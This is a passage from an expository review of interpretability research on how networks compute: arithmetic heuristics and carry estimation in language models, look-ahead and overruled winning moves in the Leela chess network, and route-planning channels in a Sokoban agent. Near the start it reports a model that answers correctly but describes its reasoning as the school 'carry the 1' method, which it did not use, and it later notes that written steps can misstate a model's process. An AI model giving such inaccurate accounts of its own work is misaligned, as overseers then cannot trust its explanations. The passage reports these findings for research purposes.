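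For 36 + 59, one path estimates the approximate size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates one for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. The estimate only has to be roughly right, but an estimate between 80 and 90 would give 85, which is ten too low.

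The digit path works like a memorised addition table. It needs a separate entry for 6 + 9 because a neuron that just adds a contribution from each digit cannot respond only to pairs whose sum ends in 5. If f(x, y) is the total input to such a neuron, then:

f(6, 9) + f(7, 8) = f(6, 8) + f(7, 9)

Suppose a neuron adds a separate contribution from each digit and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, which both end in 5, it must also be active for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, which end in 4 and 6, because these two sums use the same digits in the same positions and so have the same combined total. The model can avoid these false matches by first identifying particular pairs of digits and then grouping those with the same result.

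The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that isn't written as a sum. For example, it was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. When they traced the calculation, they found the same two paths as before and no such procedure. They think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating human-written explanations of the school method in its training text, while training shapes its internal calculation separately. This is a single example, but it shows that a model can give a correct answer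 and a sensible explanation while using a different method from the one it describes.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The three accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 could get this information from the circle with T = 10, and a range neuron could get it from the line or the largest circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons, about 1% of the total, with waves based on the helix, and this gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real inputs. The helix can therefore describe the information a neuron receives, while a heuristic describes when the neuron is active. The two paths describe the same kind of process in less detail.

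The two accounts still disagree about how the model reaches its answer. In the rotation account, the model computes a + b and later neurons turn the result into an answer, whereas in the heuristics account, many neurons each support some answers and the correct one emerges only when their contributions are added together. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features matter but regard them as part of a more complex mechanism. Some of their rules, such as the one for equal numbers, are not simple periodic functions of a, b or a + b.

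Part of the disagreement may come from differences between models. The rotation account fits GPT-J well, but the helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of the main model in the heuristics study. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama3.1-8B probably uses modified algorithms. The accounts probably describe one mechanism at different levels in GPT-J, but this is less certain for the Llama models. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

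None of the three studies found a step that carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. For two-digit sums, a sufficiently accurate estimate of the total's size makes this step unnecessary.

### Carrying in longer sums

Estimating the size becomes harder as numbers grow. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it needs the carry into a column before it has written the digits to the right.

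They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of 651.

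Noise in the estimate matters most when Φ is close to a whole number. For example, 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, while 4,444 + 5,556 is 10,000. For the thousands column, Φ is 0.999 in the first sum and 1 in the second, so a tiny error can change the carry. Wen and colleagues found that the model's errors clustered near such thresholds and that its activations changed smoothly with Φ. They could also detect and correct some wrong digits by comparing a probe's estimate of the column total with its estimate of Φ.

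On this account, the model carries out a partial algorithm. It adds a column total to a carry, as the school method does, but it only estimates the carry, and the estimate becomes unreliable near a threshold. The main evidence comes from reading activations rather than intervening on them.

A network can learn to represent the carry more explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The network encoded the carry for each digit at the space before it. According to the paper, this result doesn't conflict with the findings on large models, because their training data never required them to learn systematic carrying.

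### Comparing quantities

Heuristics also appear in a task that combines numbers with units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. An exact method could convert both lengths to the same unit. It could equally compare the numbers and the units separately, on a logarithmic scale, and add the results:

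margin = (log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

A negative margin means the second length is larger. Accuracy was high when the margin was far from zero and dropped sharply near zero.

The researchers then tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer from different kinds of information. For Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths, these explained the following shares of the variation:

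| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

Close comparisons are those where the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter. A rule based only on which number and which unit is larger cannot always get these right. It must give the same answer for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, although the correct answers differ.

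Sasaki and colleagues also replaced the parts of the activations that represent the difference in numbers and the difference in units. The model's answers followed these changes more reliably than they followed changes to the parts aligned with converted lengths. But the researchers calculated the expected answer by adding the two differences, which is the exact rule. This test therefore supports the idea that the model handles numbers and units separately, but the evidence that it combines them inexactly comes from the predictions in the table.

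They warn that their methods do not identify a unique mechanism. Even when a heuristic predicts a model's answers better than exact calculation does, the model may use both. For example, it could convert units correctly in some layers while coarser cues have more influence on its answer.

### Written steps, tools and newer models

The most detailed studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and the 2026 work on Qwen3 and Olmo 3 used relatively small ones, so the leading models of late 2026 may calculate differently. Single-token numbers also limit the findings, because the school method depends on separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that a similar analysis of models that receive digits separately might lead to different conclusions.

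Models that write out steps can also use methods that are impossible in a single pass. In answers examined by Sasaki and colleagues, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason in writing often converted the units explicitly and correctly. On easy comparisons, it sometimes just noted that one quantity was much larger.

A model can add long numbers by writing down each digit and carry. Each step then involves only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 possible cases. Memorised rules could cover all of them, so the written procedure could be exact even if the model uses no general algorithm within each step. However, the written steps may not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and Lindsey and colleagues describe other cases where they did not.

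A model with access to a calculator can use it to do arithmetic with an exact algorithm. The model then only has to choose the right operation and copy the numbers correctly, so its internal heuristics for addition have little effect on the result.

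## Look-ahead inside a chess network and the preferences that overrule it

In chess, the optimal algorithm would follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, which no computer can do from a normal position. Leela Chess Zero normally approximates this with tree search, but its policy network also plays well without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network itself does some look-ahead, using information about later moves to choose the current one.

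### What strong play leaves open

The version of Leela they studied is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and about 100 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate token and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In each layer, 24 attention heads carry information between squares. At the end, the network scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

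A slightly smaller Leela network has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess without tree search, far above most amateurs but below the best human players. The rating doesn't show how the network chooses its moves. Leela learned to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so it may have learned which moves a search tends to select without doing anything like a search itself. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once often wins one of them, and a network could recognise this pattern from the current board. Many such heuristics together might be enough for strong play.

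### Choosing puzzles that simple rules fail

Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for positions where simple rules give the wrong move. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a record of the best play by both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

The researchers filtered the puzzles using the full network and a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 weights. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, or if the full network gave any of them a probability below 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

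In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the h-pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The first move gives away a knight, so it is good only because the third move is checkmate.

### Evidence from patching, attention and probes

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues created a slightly different board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that ruined the winning move according to the full network but hardly affected the small network's output. They then ran the full network on the original board and patched in activations from the changed board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, where p is its probability:

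log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55.

The second line of evidence is that one attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often carries this information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

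Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where it lands. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The choice of first move therefore seems to depend on what the piece could do after the third move.

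Finally, they trained probes to predict the third move from the activations on the original board. Accuracy reached 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

### Look-ahead or recognition of patterns

Probe accuracy alone would not distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition. A network could recognise the knight sacrifice and the rook's checkmate as one familiar pattern, and a probe could then read h4 from its activations even if the network had never computed what happens there. The interventions are stronger evidence because they show that the network uses information stored on the future square, and that this information passes through heads that match how the piece moves. They do not reveal the procedure, and Jenner and colleagues say they cannot describe precisely how the network looks ahead.

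The researchers also do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position or compares several lines of play. They selected difficult puzzles that the network solves, so their results show that look-ahead occurs but not how common it is in ordinary games.

The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Most of the effects were weaker in the other 17%. In those puzzles, the attention weight that stood out in L12H12 had less effect than the head's other 4,095 weights combined.

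In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined this dependence by sorting puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 was the most important head when the first two moves shared a square and the third landed elsewhere. When all three landed on one square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. When all three landed on different squares, no head had a strong effect. The role of some heads also depended on whether checkmate was near.

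Cruz found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, which is the solver's fourth. Probes for the seventh move's landing square had low accuracy, but still did better than probes on a random network. The network seemed to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves similarly, and attention head L12H12 was involved in all three.

Cruz also used 609 puzzles to test whether the network considers alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the first move of another. This result goes further than that of Jenner and colleagues, who studied single lines, but it is far from showing a full search.

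These results suggest that the network uses a partial algorithm, with similar steps for moves at different distances, that works only to a limited depth and in some types of position. However, specialised mechanisms for common types of sacrifice could also explain why it depends on the type of position.

### Correct moves that disappear

A network may find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens to see which move the same Leela network would choose after each layer. To read the output after layer 8, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and kept only the later steps that rescale the activations.

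Play generally improved from layer to layer. In a tournament between these versions, the one that stopped after layer 11 had a rating of 1117. The rating rose to 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. In some puzzles, though, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first and the full network did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these **forgotten puzzles** and found the same effect in four other Leela networks.

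To study them, they filtered the Lichess puzzles in a similar way to Jenner and colleagues, with slightly different thresholds. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the full network gave each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the game had reached that point. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they compared with 23,601 solved ones:

| | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
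| Median probability of the correct move after layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the correct move in the final output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Average estimated chance of winning, before the correct move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Average estimated chance of winning, after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the solver's material balance is at some point worse than at the start. The solution's first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of these puzzles, but the network chooses a quiet move in 68.3%.

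The estimated chances of winning come from the value network, which shares its 15 layers with the policy network. When Sandmann and colleagues compared the positions that different moves lead to, the value network preferred the one after the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. At the puzzle position itself, though, it thought a loss more likely than a win. These results are compatible because the value network learned from the results of self-play games, so it estimates how the game will go if the player chooses moves as Leela does. Its estimate should then be close to an average over the possible moves:

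V(s) ≈ Σ π(m) × V(s after m)

V is the estimated chance of winning, and π(m) is the policy network's probability for move m. For forgotten puzzles, the average on the right was 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. A winning move that the policy network rarely chooses adds little to this average.

### A missed checkmate in two

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two turns by capturing on f1 with the queen, giving check. The network's probabilities for this move and four others changed as follows:

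| Move | After layer 0 | After layer 11 | After layer 12 | After layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Rook to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.3% |

The correct move already ranks first after layer 0, but this is poor evidence of look-ahead because the network may simply favour captures at this stage. Nearly all the probability is on four queen captures, three of which lose. A clearer change comes in layer 12, which contains the attention head that carries information back from the third move. There, the probability of the correct capture rises to 88.3% and that of its main rival falls to 3.3%.

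The last two layers reverse the result. The network ends up retreating the queen to c8, which gives up the forced checkmate. Stockfish evaluates Black as nearly five pawns behind after that move. Leela's own value network gives Black a 98.9% chance of losing after the retreat and a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture on f1.

Look-ahead still has some influence on the final output. When Sandmann and colleagues zeroed the weight in L12H12 that connects the third move to the first, the probability of the winning move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

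### Whether look-ahead still works in forgotten puzzles

The queen capture shows a wider problem with how a forgotten puzzle is defined. The logit lens gives 15 earlier readings, one for the input and one after each layer but the last. A puzzle can count as forgotten if any of these readings ranks the correct move first. Some readings may have been right only because they favoured captures and checks, which are usually the solution in these puzzles.

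Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test. In L12H12, the single weight had a larger effect than the other 4,095 combined in 61.6% of cases. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Part of this gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten ones.

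These tests show that information about the third move is present and affects the output, but not that it put the correct move in first place. To test whether it did, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move was still first after layer 13. Setting the weight in L12H12 to zero removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, while removing the strongest other connection in the same head, as a control, did so in 5.8%. When they also removed the matching connection from a head in layer 13, the share rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the control.

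Look-ahead information can travel by other routes, so these figures are minimums. They support the claim that the network found many of the solutions by looking ahead and then dropped them, but they do not establish this for every forgotten puzzle. In more than half of the 8,648 puzzles, the correct move had already stopped being the top-ranked move before the final layer.

### The shift towards safe moves

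To find out what replaces the correct moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured which features of a position each layer's favoured moves tend to increase. They took the features from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the program whose evaluation rules people wrote by hand. For each feature, such as the safety of the player's king, they calculated:

preference = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here c is Stockfish's score for the feature and π(m) is the probability the layer assigns to move m. On 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent's pieces and king. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

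They then tested whether this shift causes the errors by using **steering**, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a layer's activations while the network runs:

h′ = h + α × (average size of h) × v

The activations are h, and v is the direction that most increases the preference for a given feature. α sets the strength, and a negative α reduces the preference. The researchers calculated v from ordinary games, not puzzles.

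The best setting, α = −0.5 after layer 13, weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. Because the researchers chose the setting using these puzzles, they also tested it on the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that appeared in both sets. It recovered 71.7% of the remaining forgotten puzzles. Random directions helped much less on the general puzzles.

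### What steering restores

Steering could work by letting the result of look-ahead reach the output. But it could also make the network more likely to sacrifice pieces, which would solve many of these puzzles even without look-ahead.

Some of the results fit the second explanation. On the general puzzles, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those where no layer had ranked the correct move first. Given these percentages and the total of 519, nearly half of the gains must have come from the latter group. Those puzzles had no earlier correct choice to restore, although the network might still have contained useful information about later moves.

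Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their features were only proxies for move types such as captures, checks and sacrifices. Features more closely tied to these move types tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety features, including the one for the opponent's threats, worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. A general push towards these move types therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not all.

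They also steered the network after layer 2, long before the correct moves disappear. This recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the probability of the correct move changed little in the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the final layer. This suggests that steering mainly weakens the step that overrules the solution.

A more direct test would steer the network while removing the connections that carry look-ahead information. If the recovered solutions disappeared, steering must have been restoring the result of look-ahead. If they remained, the better explanation would be that steering made the network more likely to sacrifice material.

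### Why the preference pays in training

Most moves that give up a piece are bad, so avoiding them is a good heuristic in ordinary games. Training rewards a network for its average performance, and the network uses the same weights for every position. If sound sacrifices are rare enough, the network may learn little about when to make an exception.

Training might also have reinforced the wrong move in these positions, for example if the tree search that supplies the targets missed the sacrifices too. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search with its original training settings on each forgotten puzzle. The correct move received an average of 93.1% of the search's visits and was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. Training would therefore have favoured the correct move if these positions had come up, but they most likely never did. Leela differs in this from the Atari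 agents in Kangaroo, whose reward encouraged them to punch monkeys.

The same experiment shows the benefit and the cost of the final layer. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is lower when the policy network's probabilities are closer to the results of the search:

| | Error after layer 13 | Error in the final output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 1.716 | 2.223 | +0.507 |
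| Solved puzzles | 1.026 | 0.523 | −0.503 |

The loss on forgotten puzzles and the gain on solved ones are almost the same size, so the final layer reduces the average error on a mixture of the two as long as fewer than about half are forgotten. This comparison favours the final layer, because the solved puzzles are by definition those it gets right. But it also added about 600 rating points in the tournament, where nobody had selected positions by whether the layer got them right.

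The final layer does much more than make play safer, and nobody has worked out how its weights produce the preference for safer play. Sandmann and colleagues describe the layer as a primary cause of the forgotten puzzles, but not the only one. They intervened on only one network.

### What tree search recovers

Tree search corrects most of the policy network's errors in endgames and some of those in positions that depend on parity. To see whether it also recovers forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues gave it different numbers of positions to evaluate. They compared the normal program with a version that took its move probabilities from layer 13 but kept the same value network:

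| Positions evaluated | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, final layer | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | >99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | >99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

The figures are the share of puzzles in which the program played the correct first move. Search recovers the forgotten solutions because the value network usually rates the position as winning once the search has tried the right move. With a small search budget, the final layer delays this by giving the right move a low probability. The final layer's advantage on the solved puzzles almost disappears after 32 evaluations.

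In 49 forgotten puzzles, the search with training settings did not rank the correct move first. In most of these, the value network rated the position after that move as losing, so the search spent little time on it.

A network that runs without an outside search has no such correction. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar findings in language models, where a correct answer can be read from the middle layers but later layers replace it with one that follows false examples in the prompt. They leave open whether later layers also replace solutions that a language model finds by mathematical reasoning.

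## Planning inside a Sokoban agent

The research on Leela shows that information about later moves affects the current one, but not how the network computes that information. Researchers have worked out much more of the procedure in a smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of floor and wall squares and must push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull boxes or push two at once.

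Some pushes therefore can't be undone. To push a box right, the player has to stand on its left. A box in the top-left corner of a room has walls to its left and above it, so the player can't stand where they would need to in order to push it right or down, and the walls stop it from moving left or up. The level is lost unless that corner is a target. Such a mistake can look like progress, for example when a box on the nearest target blocks the way to another.

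### An agent trained by reward alone

Guez, Mirza and colleagues designed the agent, a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). It is a recurrent network whose stored state has the same layout as the board. It is also convolutional, like KataGo's network, so it applies the same weights at every square. Each layer has 32 channels. In the DRC(3,3) version, three layers run three times before each move.

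In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC(3,3) network with 1.29 million weights for two billion moves. Its 900,000 training levels were 10×10 grids with four boxes and a wall around the edge, which left an 8×8 area for play. The agent earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. Its training included no worked solutions, and no tree search ran outside the network.

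The first sign of planning came from giving the agent extra time. Researchers showed it the starting board several times before letting it move, so the network could keep updating its state. With six of these thinking steps, the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved rose from 76.6% to 81.3%, and the share of hard levels rose from 42.8% to 49.7%. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without it.

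Extra computation steps should help a network that plans, but they might also help one that needs several updates to combine many heuristics. Telling them apart requires looking at what changes inside the network during those steps.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on another DRC(3,3). For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes that received only the board. Together, their predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate during thinking steps.

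Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally took the short route. They changed its stored state by adding the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and the direction that led onto the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

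| Route changed | Direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | From random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | From random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore uses the information that the probes read, at least in these simple levels. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test, trying to change the direction of single pushes in standard levels. They succeeded in 49.3% of cases on average, and at least one of the three other directions worked in 82.5% of cases. Many failures seemed to involve pushes that would have trapped the box. Their probe also predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, so the stored plan can cover most of a level.

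### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a loop without moving a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with each step. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels and found that most began in the first five steps. On hard levels, plans were less accurate at the start of a loop than at the same time in other games, and they then improved about 60% faster per step.

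Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. The researchers also replaced each loop with an equal number of thinking steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then made the same next 30 moves as it had after the loop. Finally, they trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still. The smaller the penalty, the more often these agents stood still instead of walking in loops.

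These results support the view that training rewarded the loops because they gave the network time to improve its plan, but they do not show that the agent represents this purpose. A probe did poorly at detecting whether the agent was in a loop, and some loops seem accidental.

### How the network builds a route

In *Interpreting learned search* (2025, revised in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced how the weights produce these plans. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of a route, and they call these **path channels**. For instance, in a channel for pushing boxes down, a strong signal on a square means that a box there will be pushed down.

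An invented board shows the process in simplified form. B is the box, T is the target, and the edge of each drawing is a wall. The signs > and v mark squares from which the plan pushes the box right or down:

```
  1. Start        2. Extend       3. Choose

  . . . . .       . . . . .       . . . . .
  . B > . .       . B > > v       . B . . .
  . v . . v       . v . . v       . v . . .
  . . . > T       . > > > T       . > > > T
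```

The first stage of the network starts short pieces of route at the box and the target. The layers then extend these pieces forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The connections for straight lines are stronger than those for turns, and other signals stop a route at a target or wall. In the second drawing, the pieces have joined into two complete routes of five pushes each.

Both routes start on the box's own square, which now has signals for both "right" and "down". Signals for different directions on the same square weaken each other, so a small advantage for one of them grows until the other disappears. The rest of the losing route then fades. Leaving out turns and a few other details, the update for direction d on square s is roughly:

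new a(s, d) = f [ w × a(behind s, d) + w × a(ahead of s, d) − v × Σ a(s, other directions) + b(s) ]

Here a is the strength of a signal, w sets how strongly routes extend, and v sets how strongly rival directions suppress each other. The board input b(s) is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls. The function f keeps the result within fixed limits.

The same connections remove dead ends. Suppose that three wall squares (#) close off the route on the right:

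```
  1. Extend       2. Prune

  . . . . .       . . . . .
  . B > > >       . B . . .
  . v # # #       . v # # #
  . > > > T       . > > > T
```

When the upper route reaches the edge, the wall produces a negative signal. The extension weights carry the signal back along the route, as they do with positive signals, and the route disappears square by square.

Two boxes may also need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network stores the later push in a separate long-term channel, where the earlier push cannot suppress it. Once the agent has made the first push, the network moves the second into a short-term channel. The short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and the long-term channels cover roughly the next 10 to 50.

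### Testing the account

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels hold the plan by erasing what those channels had stored over earlier steps. They replaced the channels' contents with what the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting from a blank state. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

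They also changed the activations in different channels on 10,000 moves and measured how often they could make the agent choose a different action:

| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes and the agent | 88.1% |
| Path channels for boxes only | 86.3% |
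| Path channels for the agent only | 53.2% |

The first two results are weak evidence about planning, because these channels come just before the output. The score for boxes is more informative, and is slightly above the 82.5% from the earlier probe. The score for the agent's own path is low partly because that path matters only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was pushing one.

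Other experiments tested individual steps of the planning process. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two rival routes both stayed active. When they made the negative signals at a wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change kept a fading route from being erased in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure may be because short-term signals can also fade when a rival direction wins.

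Four other DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights, have the same kinds of channels and extension weights. The mechanism is therefore not an accident of one training run, though other types of network may learn something different.

### Comparison with a textbook search

A textbook method called A* gives a reference algorithm for Sokoban. It stores complete positions, each recording where the player and all the boxes are. It repeatedly takes the stored position with the lowest value of:

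f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

A* search repeatedly takes the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining, then adds every position that one more move can reach. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used it to find optimal solutions, estimating the remaining moves as the total distance from each box to its nearest target. This estimate is never too high, because one move shifts at most one box by one square. A* therefore finds a shortest solution whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. An 8×8 playing area with four boxes has at most about 38 million positions, and the program took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level.

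The agent has counterparts to several parts of this method:

| Part of the search | A* | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Stores the whole board | Stores routes for each box separately |
| Effects of moves | Applies the exact rules | Extension weights encode changes of position, and walls give negative signals |
| Choosing what to explore | Uses f | Tends to extend routes towards nearby boxes and targets, for reasons not fully known |
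| Comparing plans | Counts moves | Compares the strength of signals |
| Abandoning a failed plan | Moves on to the next stored position | Sends a negative signal back along the route |
| Guarantee | Finds a shortest solution if one exists | None |

Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the agent did not search, because they had found neither multiple plans held at once nor values for comparing them. The later work found both, but in an unusual form. The competing plans are usually parts of a route for one box, and the signal that stores a route also serves as its value.

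That value doesn't measure a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the pieces from the box and the target meet there first. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) confirmed this by starting the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both needed two more squares, the network chose the longer one because its straight final stretch produced a stronger signal. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The training reward penalises every move, but instead of comparing route lengths, the network has learned a heuristic that normally gives the same result.

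Treating boxes separately can also cause problems when the boxes depend on each other. In one level, the agent repeatedly pushed a box onto a target, removed it and put another box there. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to a known weakness of planners that work on one goal at a time. They say this behavior is rare and the agent resolves most such conflicts, but they cannot explain how it decides when to switch between boxes.

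Twenty-one of the network's channels have no clear meaning, although some seem to matter on difficult levels. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes makes the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason. These choices may come from heuristics that influence an otherwise general procedure.

An approximate method can still be useful when time is short. In tests by Guez and colleagues, a larger DRC solved 80% of their hardest levels in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took 10 hours.

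### Larger boards

The path-building weights are the same on every square, so in principle they can work on a board of any size, but the output stage accepts only a 10×10 grid. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that predicts the agent's next move from the last layer. The probe matched the original output on only 77.9% of moves, but it let the agent play larger levels.

In a public collection of levels made by people, the agent solved 221 of the 486 that fitted within 10×10, and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. Larger levels often have more boxes and harder puzzles, so these figures do not isolate the effect of size. Guez and colleagues had found that adding boxes alone reduced performance only slightly. With seven boxes on a board of the usual size, their DRC(3,3) solved only 3.5% fewer levels.

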